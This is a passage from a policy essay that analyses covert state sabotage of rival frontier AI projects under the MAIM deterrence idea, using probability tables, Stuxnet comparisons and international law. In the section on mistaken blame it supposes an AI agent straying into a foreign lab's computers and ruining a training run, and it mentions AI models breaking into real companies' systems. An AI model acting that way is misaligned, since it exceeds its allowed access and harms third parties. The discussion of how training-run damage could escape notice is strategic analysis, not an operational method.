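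### A known policy and denied acts

The same paper says states should explain the escalation ladder to one another. Each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. For example, China would have to be ready to sabotage, the United States would have to know this, China would have to know that the United States knows it, and so on. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article published in TIME the week the paper came out, two of the paper's three authors wrote that the United States "must make clear" that destabilising AI projects will provoke retaliation.

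*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks acknowledged in his interview that, as far as he knew, nobody in China was discussing the idea yet.

A state can announce a general policy and deny particular acts without contradicting itself. Israel came close to doing this. After 1981 it openly said it would stop any enemy in the region from getting nuclear weapons, but for years it would not say whether it had killed Iranian scientists.

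*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems, recommends something similar for the United States as a possible victim. Washington would issue a short, deliberately vague public warning against stealing or sabotaging American AI and keep the detailed plans largely classified. But the proposed punishments include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, which everyone can see, so a thief would know when the United States had carried out its threat. If a threat were instead carried out through sabotage and then denied, the target might not know.

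Announcing the policy would also change how a developer reads its own failures. Take the earlier illustration, in which sabotaged projects fail 60 percent of the time and ordinary ones 30 percent. Suppose that a rival's announcement raises the developer's initial suspicion from 10 to 50 percent. Out of 1,000 such projects:

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged projects that fail | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
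| Ordinary projects that fail | 270 of 900 | 150 of 500 |
| Chance that sabotage caused or accompanied a failure | 60 in 330, about 18 percent | 300 in 450, about 67 percent |

Training is as unpredictable as before and the attack is the same, but the developer now thinks sabotage more likely than not because its rival has told it what to look for. The attacker still has some protection, since a two-thirds probability is not proof and a government might hesitate to make its suspicion public. Even so, the sabotage is now close to an open secret, and the diplomatic fallout will stay small only if the victim shows restraint.

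A third of the failures in the right-hand column happened without any sabotage, and the developer can't tell which ones. The state that announced the policy might welcome the blame for these accidents, since a run of them could discourage the developer without the state having to do anything. But the state could also face retaliation for sabotage it didn't commit.

A developer that correctly concludes it was sabotaged may still not know who did it. MAIM is mutual, so if it worked as its supporters hope, several states would have made it known that they were ready to sabotage rival projects. An American company would suspect both China and Russia, and Delaney thinks Russia may have the stronger motive because it has few other ways to compete in AI.

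Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

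In these examples, though, only the limit is vague. If NATO shot down a Russian jet, Moscow would know what had happened and roughly why. Covert sabotage makes the response vague too, and the target may never learn that it crossed a limit.

This is a problem for the escalation ladder. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, if all other communication fails, early and mild attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney reports a similar argument, that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But a developer that blames bad luck will miss the warning. The attacking government may then believe its warning was ignored and attack openly. In that case, covert sabotage would have caused the misreading that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want common knowledge to prevent.

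A private explanation would avoid this if the saboteur trusted the other government to keep it secret. Otherwise, a state can hope to deter some projects by announcing its policy and delay others with secret attacks, but the announcement makes the attacks much harder to deny, and the denials leave the target without evidence that the announced threat is real.

### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, published a critique soon after the paper. They argued that even a credible threat might fail, because a government loses about as much by halting its AI program as by going ahead and being attacked, since it ends up without the program either way.

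Suppose, as an invented example, that a government values success at 100, the project costs 10, and the government gains and pays nothing if it stops. If sabotage would only deprive it of success, going ahead makes sense whenever the project has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving, so sabotage must work at least 90 percent of the time to deter it. If a successful attack would also destroy 100 worth of other business, such as computing for ordinary customers, sabotage that works 45 percent of the time is enough. Both required success rates rise if the government expects its rival to win the race once it stops.

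The RAND objection is therefore strongest against covert sabotage. An attack that passes for bad luck spoils one project and leaves the rest of the business alone, so the target loses little more than it would by giving up the project, and the attack would have to be extremely reliable to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on AI projects would be reliable at all, and add that the victim's threats of retaliation might deter an attacker that was unsure of success. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also requires the threatened harm to be greater than what the target stands to gain, as one of seven conditions for deterrence.

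Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the threats focused on the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. A rival that kept refusing to negotiate or let anyone inspect its work would also reveal its intentions.

The first two benefits are plausible, but they amount to slowing and steering a project, which is less than the paper claimed. The third is doubtful when the attacks are covert, because a company that strengthens its defences after a series of unexplained failures may simply be protecting its business.

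MAIM would deter better if both sides stopped their own projects. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also agree to limit its own, which would make it easier for Washington to give way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show why mutual restraint may be difficult. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China each choose once, and both would grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing whoever cheats, but Root finds that repetition makes the competition worse in his model. Deniable sabotage would make cooperation harder still, because a government can't reliably punish cheating that it mistakes for an accident.

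Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence stable, including attribution. A nuclear power knows who has launched missiles at it, but advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style or attack without any obvious operator. Hendrycks and Khoja think this applies the wrong standard. A state retaliating under MAD has to know who attacked it, but under MAIM it attacks because a rival's project alarms it, and it already knows whose project that is.

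This answers the objection as it applies to the decision to attack. Attribution still matters afterwards, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on it, because they want early attacks to show that a state is willing to go further. A developer that doesn't know which state attacked it can hardly judge how far that state will go, and has nobody to negotiate with.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

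Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would frighten governments into attacking too early with or without MAIM. That is probably true of a government that expects imminent defeat. But a leader who has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel obliged to act on evidence he would otherwise have treated with caution, because backing down would be embarrassing.

### Coercion or self-defence

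The RAND critics called threats to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this charge by claiming self-defence.

A threat can be both coercive and defensive. It is coercive if it tries to change someone's behaviour by promising harm, and people sometimes make such threats to defend themselves. The disagreement is over whether a training run, or a recursion, is dangerous enough and close enough to justify an attack.

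Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. But the longer a recursion takes, the less imminent the danger is when the sabotage begins, and the closer it comes to what Mueller calls preventive war. A state that had a year to act could also use that time to negotiate.

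The danger of losing control supports a different justification for sabotage. A government that loses control of its AI has not deliberately threatened anyone, so its neighbours cannot call it an aggressor. They might still feel entitled to interfere, as they might if it ran a nuclear reactor without proper cooling. This argument would also apply to a reckless project in a friendly country, so a state that sabotaged only its rivals' projects would have trouble using it.

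Secrecy also weakens the claim of self-defence. The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it immediately to the Security Council, which the state cannot do while denying the act. If norms change as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, governments will have much less need to deny such attacks. Deniability is most useful before then, while most other countries would still regard such an attack as unprovoked and its target as a lawful business.

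The target's view of the threat may matter more than which side has the better argument. Wildeford and Delaney think American politicians could portray a slowdown under Chinese threats as giving in to blackmail, even if it was in the country's interest. Delaney mentions that secret pressure might make it easier to give way, because a president could present the slowdown as a decision about safety. This would work only if the president had understood the message.

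Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives to such threats. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the country resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough without trying to prevent it.

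### Delaney's estimate

Delaney tried to put a number on MAIM as a forecast, taking the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He divided the argument into three steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Step | His probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70 percent | 70 percent |
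| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60 percent | 42 percent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent | About 25 percent |

He counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country ceases to be a great power. He puts the first step at 70 percent because he expects Chinese officials to understand AI much better in the coming years, though they may still dismiss talk of total dominance as speculation. On the second step, he thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong but leaders and institutions may struggle to act on it. On the third, he expects that China could do serious damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans would very much want to avoid a major war.

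The final figure is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.252. Delaney says that he treats the steps as largely independent. He does not need to, because each probability already assumes the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct even when the steps affect one another. The connections do matter when changing a number. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so a reader who thinks the United States is 80 percent likely to back down should raise the second step too. Changing only the last step gives about 34 percent, while raising both to 80 percent gives about 45 percent.

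Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that all this slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be at least 42 percent, because the second step already includes such a delay. The 25 percent better fits his other description of the outcome, that the United States gives up trying to develop superintelligence alone. It may be too low even for that, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the threat alone works and China never has to attack.

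These figures cover all the attacks Delaney considers, from hacking a training run to exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States, so deniable sabotage would account for only part of the total. He thinks China is much more likely to use the mildest methods than the most extreme ones, but he gives no separate probability that the mild ones would cause a six-month delay.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), credible limits on how the United States would use a decisive lead in AI could reassure China if it were only worried about American domination, though the United States would struggle to convince China if it were already certain. Secretly sabotaging Chinese laboratories in the meantime would make those limits much harder to believe.

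## 2025 and 2026: whether an AI project can be delayed in secret

Delaney's forecast leaves open whether hidden attacks could cause a long delay by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is vulnerable to state sabotage today. They write that most laboratories have lax security and that frontier work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. However, they name no case of such sabotage. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI work, beyond restricting exports, and left the question for later research. Outsiders could not tell a good clandestine campaign from no campaign, so the lack of known cases proves little. It is more useful to compare an AI project with the target that saboteurs are known to have attacked.

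### An enrichment plant and an AI project

| Feature | Iran's enrichment program | A frontier AI project | Easier to delay in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | A few plants, with most machines at Natanz | One training run in one or a few places, but many rival developers | Enrichment |
| Replacing losses | Centrifuges that Iran built itself, with thousands in storage by 2010 | Chips from a few suppliers, for owners with a great deal of money | Unclear |
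| Saved copies | None, since a broken rotor is scrap | Earlier versions of the model | Enrichment |
| Ownership | The state | Usually private companies that compete with one another | Enrichment |
| Outsiders who might notice | Inspectors who counted the machines | Customers, if the attack reaches the computers that serve them | Unclear |
| Speed of progress | Years | Months | AI, because a short delay matters more |

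Saved copies of the model probably make the largest difference. Developers save versions as they train it and, as Abecassis points out, they track its performance closely. If something damages the model, they can go back to the last good version. The attacker therefore delays the project by roughly the time it takes engineers to discover the damage and find its cause.

Suppose someone begins sabotaging a hypothetical 100-day training run on day 40. If the engineers notice on day 45 and spend a week finding the fault, the run finishes 12 days late. If they don't notice until day 100, they have to spend the same week finding the fault and then repeat 60 days of work, so the run finishes 67 days late. An attacker who wants a two-month delay therefore has to do enough damage to ruin the model without being noticed until almost the end of the run.

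Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count on the unpredictability of training to hide such damage. Abecassis agrees that developers cannot predict some abilities, such as how good the next model will be at finding flaws in software. But he thinks they would plausibly notice interference with the overall performance they measure during training. Damage to particular abilities would therefore be easier to hide than a general failure, which would do the developer the most harm. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, so a company with a disappointing model might recover part of the loss without ever learning that it had been sabotaged.

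If malware destroyed equipment, developers could not recover by restoring an earlier version. Abecassis expects such malware to cause a slowdown at most, since by his figure even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Natanz was also an unusually uniform target, with thousands of copies of one machine in one hall. AI developers may spread their work over different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and staff can turn off the power once they notice an attack.

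Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply of chips a better target, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. That would be far longer than the delay anyone expects from spoiling a training run, and money would not help a developer with nobody to buy from. But it would be hard to do secretly. Export controls are public laws, and an attack on a major chip factory would hurt all its customers, quite possibly including the attacker's own companies. If the supply were left intact, a large developer could replace damaged chips fairly easily, given what Mazarr calls the "breakneck pace of AI investment" in both countries.

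Having several private companies work on AI protects the United States from sabotage more than it protects any one company. Iran had one enrichment program, whereas Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, counts at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States. If the leading American company were two months ahead of the next one, sabotage that delayed it by six months would delay the country by only two, because the second company would take the lead. To delay the country by six months, China would have to sabotage several companies at about the same time, and a cluster of failures would look much more suspicious than one. This protection disappears if a single company has made a breakthrough that the others can't copy, which is the case Stokes has in mind.

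Customers are less likely to expose sabotage of a training run than sabotage of a running service. They notice within minutes if a service stops working, but they would see only a late or mediocre product if a training run were spoiled, and that can have many innocent causes. Outsiders learned of the losses at Natanz from inspectors' counts, but AI developers have no such inspectors.

The pace of AI progress is the one feature that clearly helps the attacker. A delay of a few months made little difference to a program that Iran pursued for decades, but the American lead over China in AI is about that long. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so delaying a model also delays the research it would have helped with. However, AI systems can also help engineers look for a fault. The damage is further limited because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, progress comes partly from better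 algorithms and chips. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is down, and the repeated run may be better than the one they lost.

Each operation would probably cause a shorter delay than the one at Natanz, although each month of delay would matter more. A state that wanted a long delay would have to sabotage the project repeatedly.

### Six operations in a row

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state needs to delay a rival by 12 months and that each operation yields two months. It needs six operations. If each has a 20 percent chance of exposure and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six stay hidden is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Other assumptions give these results:

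| Chance of exposure each time | All three stay hidden (6 months of delay) | All six stay hidden (12 months of delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent |
| 10 percent | 73 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 percent | 51 percent | 26 percent |
| 30 percent | 34 percent | 12 percent |

To have a 90 percent chance of keeping all six operations secret, the attacker would need to keep the risk of exposure below 2 percent for each one. If the risk is 20 percent each time, an attacker that stops after its first exposure gains about seven months of delay on average, even counting the full two months from the exposed operation.

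Assuming that the operations are independent favors the saboteur, because it means that the victim learns nothing from them. A developer that has lost three training runs will examine the fourth more closely. It may hire outside investigators, check results on separate machines or watch its own staff. If the risk of discovery started at 20 percent and rose by five points with each operation, the chance of keeping all six secret would fall to 9 percent. The operations would probably also share programmers, tools and informants, so one discovery could expose the rest, as the second version of Stuxnet exposed the first.

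There could be an exception that favours the saboteur if it does not know how good the victim's security is. If half of all developers would never notice anything and the other half would catch 40 percent of operations, the average risk of detection per operation is still 20 percent, but the chance that all six operations stay hidden is about 52 percent. An attacker that has gone undetected several times has some reason to think its victim is careless. This advantage lasts only as long as the victim stays careless through a year of expensive failures.

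Two months of delay per operation is also a generous estimate, because in the invented training run only damage that nobody noticed until the end caused that much delay. Hackers also need time to prepare. The four attacks on Ukraine that Maschmeyer measured took between 3 and 31 months, so six operations close together would require several teams working in parallel, and more people could make a mistake or reveal the plan.

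Abecassis has seen games of two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, only more slowly, and he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even open strikes stop AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is limited, and players can only do what the organisers consider possible. Still, the result resembles Natanz, where Iran lost centrifuges but continued enriching uranium.

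A campaign that slows both countries equally would not help a state that is trying to catch up. It might help everyone if the extra time went into safety research, but a government that orders secret sabotage because it fears losing will probably use the time to work on its own models.

### Knowing when to act

An attacker also has to know which project to sabotage and when, and Arnold thinks this is MAIM's weakest point. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead, and sabotage a harmless project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would do nothing until it was too late.

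Governments can estimate how many chips and data centres a rival country has, but new algorithms may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less on it than American companies spent on their frontier models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A developer that can train a good model cheaply is also harder to delay through sabotage, because it can afford to train the model again.

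The work is also scattered across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Better spying would help, but Arnold warns that it could raise tensions by itself, since a spy needs much the same access to follow a rival's progress as to steal its work. Sabotage requires similar access. A company that finds a foreign intruder in its computers can't tell whether he came to watch, copy or break something, and its government may assume the worst.

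Any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, but deniability may make it worse. A president who has to defend a missile strike in public has a strong reason to be sure of the evidence first. If he expects sabotage to stay secret, he can act on a weaker suspicion, and he will sabotage more harmless projects.

Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make spying less necessary. Abecassis finds this circular because the threat applies only to dangerous projects, and a state cannot tell which projects are dangerous without the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure. He sees an unattractive way out, in which a state threatens things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI until its rival accepts inspections.

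Covert sabotage may also take too long. Abecassis fears a very fast recursion, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to have months or years to respond, and Delaney also expects them to have time to notice unless there is a sudden jump. That would be enough time for an open attack, since a missile can arrive within the hour, but perhaps not for a covert operation, which may need most of those months just to get in if it starts from nothing. The attacker would need to have gained access earlier, while the project still looked harmless.

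Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both far more easily than they can monitor an algorithm, so an attacker would have better evidence that a rival had crossed the line. But the attacker would have less justification for responding with force, because a rival that had built a large data centre would not yet have done anything more.

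When governments lack clear information, they rely on what they already believe. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND's finding that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they think change will be rapid and the first to reach AGI will stay ahead. A government with those beliefs might well interpret a chip order as a bid for dominance.

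Sarah Kreps argues from the same uncertainty that faster development could improve stability. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she says the danger lies largely in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are prone to miscalculate. If she is right, sabotage that successfully delayed a project would do harm by prolonging that period. Her argument assumes that the world will be safer once AGI exists, which supporters of MAIM would dispute.

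### If better security leaves only missiles

Covert sabotage may not remain possible, because frontier projects will probably become much harder to break into as governments and companies realise what is at stake, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI*. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in their own software, and could improve physical security and surveillance. If hackers and insiders could no longer do enough damage, a state that still wanted to stop the project could use only missiles. It might then fire on a data centre, wrongly believing that its rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps after the rival had started to hide its work.

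They do not claim to know that this will happen. It depends on whether AI helps hackers or defenders more, which nobody knows yet. They also note that severe, precisely targeted cyberattacks seem hard even for states with leading hackers, which have managed few of them in wars. If so, the covert option was never as good as its supporters assume, and a modest improvement in security would be enough to rule it out.

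Hendrycks and Khoja expect defences to improve slowly, because security takes time and effort that a company would rather spend on staying competitive. Under MAIM, states would also avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A company would probably struggle to follow this advice, because the defences that keep out Chinese saboteurs also keep out thieves, blackmailers and other countries' spies. Sabotage would also undermine the advice, since the first operation to become public would give every developer in the country a reason to spend more on security.

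Hendrycks and Khoja have almost the same fear as the other side in this dispute. They warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. If data centres are too large and hot to bury, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, then security will prevent covert sabotage but leave the centres exposed to open attack. Iran, by contrast, buried its centrifuges to protect them from bombs, but saboteurs could still reach them underground.

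A state that could no longer rely on sabotage would not necessarily attack, because a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate even if its computers had become harder to hack. Some governments that would have ordered sabotage would probably do nothing or negotiate instead. The danger comes from the few that expect total defeat, and sabotage was supposed to give those same governments an alternative to war.

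### Mistaken blame

By 2026 a developer that found signs of an attack had more suspects. Criminals and spies were using AI to carry out more attacks, and in some security tests AI models got into the systems of real companies. A damaged training run might be the work of a foreign state, a blackmailer, a competitor or an AI agent that nobody had told to attack.

An increase in other intrusions gives a state saboteur better cover. If AI developers suffer 100 damaging intrusions in a year and 20 are state sabotage, an investigator who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them is sabotage at 20 percent. If the other 80 double to 160 while the sabotage stays the same, that chance falls to about 11 percent. But if victims wrongly blame a state for 5 percent of the other intrusions, they will also make eight false accusations a year instead of four, and any of them could start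 a crisis.

AI agents also raise a problem that the research on attribution by Baliga and colleagues did not cover. In their model the culprit is always a state that decided to attack, and the victim's threat to retaliate can influence that decision, but no threat can deter an accident. Suppose an American company's AI agent strayed into a Chinese laboratory's computers and ruined a training run. Investigators in Beijing would find an American system on the laboratory's computers. Washington would truthfully deny ordering the attack, but it would also deny an attack it had ordered. It might not even know at first that an American system was responsible.

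*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which people playing senior officials responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. At first, the players knew only that an attack had taken place and that the government was struggling to establish who was behind it. They came to want faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan, and they regarded preparation before the crisis as crucial. An invented scenario can't show how likely such an event is, or whether real leaders would wait for the analysis. But a government that has prepared only for attacks by states could easily blame a state for an attack that no state carried out.

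In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should build their AI strategies around resilience and managing risk, partly because damaging incidents may become a lasting feature of life with AI. If they do, a government would regularly face failures with unclear causes, and would probably suspect any rival it had already caught sabotaging its companies.

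A foreign state that secretly encourages people to oppose a new data centre may delay its construction, and may hide its role just as a saboteur would. But it damages nothing, and local residents and officials still make the decision. Governments have good reasons to object to such influence campaigns without calling them sabotage. If they used that word, they might also treat a neighbour who worries about noise or electricity bills as a foreign agent.

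### Restraint and resilience

The alternatives to sabotage rest on the hope that rivals would do better by leaving each other alone. Root's simplest game ends in mutual sabotage, but Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. Game theory can support either conclusion, depending on what the players stand to gain and lose.

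Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how with a simple example about racing. The numbers below are what one country gets, and only their order matters.

| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in the view of those who favour racing | 4 | 2 |
| Races, after their corrections | 3 | 1 |

Those who favour racing think a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning because a lead in AI may not bring dominance, and the value of a two-sided race because of the risk of catastrophe. A country that is certain its rival will hold back then gains nothing by racing. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense. But with these numbers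 racing never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so even a small doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice.

That makes trust very valuable, and secret sabotage is an efficient way to destroy it. Root's later versions of his game add the growing dangers of misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals and the spread of dangerous technology. Conditions for cooperation can then appear, because both governments fear the technology as well as each other.

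Even a sincere promise of restraint is hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two main problems with an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. First, a promise made today would have to hold in a future where America was far stronger and the penalty for breaking its word was trivial by comparison. Second, America's leaders, or their intentions, could change before then. A promise not to sabotage is less demanding because a state can start keeping it at once, but nobody can see it being kept.

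Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. He combines a formal commitment not to attack the other side's AI progress with better intelligence about that progress, continued investment so that the United States does not fall far behind, and above all resilience. For AI projects, resilience means dispersing and concealing parts of the system, defending and hardening them, and keeping spare capacity. He also wants the whole country to be able to withstand attacks and accidents that involve AI. As in the Cold War, neither side would then gain much by striking first.

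This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that rivals need not panic, and they say that a hardened, opaque race would invite panic. Mazarr wants projects to be hard to destroy so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Both concerns are fair, and the choice between the two plans depends largely on how suddenly a lead in AI could become decisive. Mazarr expects slow, uneven progress, and his plan would be much less safe if he were wrong.

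Frelinger and Mueller try to rely less on such predictions. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. It would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. The strategy has a practical advantage over sabotage, because a country can strengthen its own data centres and power grid without knowing what is happening in anyone else's laboratory. But it would do little to reassure a government that is far behind and doubts it could survive a rival's breakthrough.

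## 2010 to 2026: effects on the norms that protect civilian infrastructure

If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI projects, as Mazarr suggests, they would partly be repeating rules they have already accepted. International law forbids most peacetime attacks on another country's civilian infrastructure, including covert ones. But governments wrote the oldest of these rules with soldiers and bombs in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to sabotage that corrupts a computation.

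### The rules in peacetime

Two rules of international law cover interference milder than the force banned by the UN Charter. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as economic policy. The rule of sovereignty forbids a state from exercising power on another's territory without consent. Governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to hacking. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty covers it, while France says that an intrusion into French computers may violate its sovereignty.

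In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law. Governments generally read it as a norm for peacetime. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and Britain added data centres to its list in 2024.

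| Rule | What it forbids | Would secretly spoiling a foreign training run break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | Force against another state, except in self-defence or with Security Council approval | Probably, if equipment breaks; doubtful, if only the model suffers |
| Non-intervention | Coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself | Disputed, because a government that blames bad luck doesn't know anyone is pressing it |
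| Sovereignty | Exercising power on another state's territory without its consent | Yes, if agents enter the building; disputed, if hackers work from abroad |
| UN norm of 2015 | Unlawful cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public | Perhaps not, because an unfinished model serves no customers |

### How the Tallinn Manual experts classed Stuxnet

The best-known legal assessment of Stuxnet is in the Tallinn Manual (2013), which about twenty legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. They considered a cyber operation a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. Stuxnet had broken machines, so they agreed that it was a use of force.

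Legal experts disagreed over whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, a graver category than a use of force and one that entitles the victim to fight back in self-defence. Some thought the damage to the centrifuges was serious enough to qualify, unless the attackers could show that they were forestalling an attack on themselves. On that view, Iran might have had a right to respond with military force. Otherwise, most lawyers would have limited it to peaceful countermeasures. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence, so by its reading Stuxnet's sponsors may have exposed themselves to a lawful counterattack.

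Fast16 is a harder case because it broke nothing and only made a program give wrong answers. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a page in the NATO centre's online guide, notes that even in wartime, lawyers disagree about whether an operation that merely manipulates data is an "attack". A secretly spoiled training run would raise the same doubt, so existing law is least clear about the sabotage that is easiest to hide.

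### Why secrecy is no legal defence

These rules have no exception for secret acts. A state breaks international law when its own conduct violates one of its obligations, even if no one can prove it. In early 1984 the CIA secretly mined Nicaragua's harbours and had the rebels it supported claim responsibility. Two years later the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the ban on force, the rule of non-intervention and Nicaragua's sovereignty.

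Secrecy can weaken the attacker's legal case. The Court noted that the United States had not reported its operations to the Security Council, which hardly fitted its claim to be acting in self-defence. The law of countermeasures would not justify sabotage either. It sometimes lets a state break an obligation to make another state stop its own breach, but training an AI model breaches no obligation. Secrecy protects the attacker only in practice, because a victim without proof will struggle to win a case or gather support for sanctions.

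### Does a hidden breach weaken the rule?

Covert sabotage may do little harm to the norms that protect civilian infrastructure. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception. Poznansky's explanation of covert action suggests that hiding a breach may have a similar effect. A government that denies sabotaging a foreign data centre claims no right to do so, and other governments can't cite its denial as a precedent.

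Governments learn from what happens to one another. If a state damages foreign infrastructure and nobody punishes it or objects, intelligence agencies elsewhere will conclude that they can do the same. Officials planning an operation probably care more about what happened to the last attacker than about the legal case it could have made.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies how legal rules develop, concluded in 2018 that silence can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A victim that blames its own engineers for the damage is not in a position to react to sabotage, so its silence is not evidence of acceptance. Silence from a government that knows about the sabotage may be stronger evidence, though the government may simply fear a war. The rule protecting civilian infrastructure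 could formally remain in force even if states stop expecting one another to obey it.

Both accounts predict that the saboteur will keep quiet, so its silence doesn't favor either one. What happens after exposure is more useful evidence. If hiding preserves the norm, exposed attackers should keep denying or excusing their attacks, and governments should keep affirming the rule and protesting breaches. If unpunished breaches erode the norm, protests should become rarer, and later attackers should hide less or cite earlier attacks as justification.

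### What states said and did after Stuxnet

The United States did not claim a right to carry out the Stuxnet operation. In September 2012, three months after American officials described the operation to the *New York Times*, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said in a speech that international law applied in cyberspace. He added that cyber operations causing significant destruction would probably count as force. The next year a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that the UN Charter applied to cyberspace, and the norm on critical infrastructure followed in 2015. These governments probably would not have written down the norm if Stuxnet had badly weakened it.

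Protests against Stuxnet were weak. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said in January 2011 that the malware could have caused another Chernobyl and called for an investigation, but Iran played down the damage and never took the case to the Security Council. Unlike Israel's open bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981, which the Council condemned within two weeks, Stuxnet gave governments no occasion to restate the rule against such attacks. Iran protested more strongly in 2021, when it called the blackout at Natanz nuclear terrorism and complained to the UN Secretary-General.

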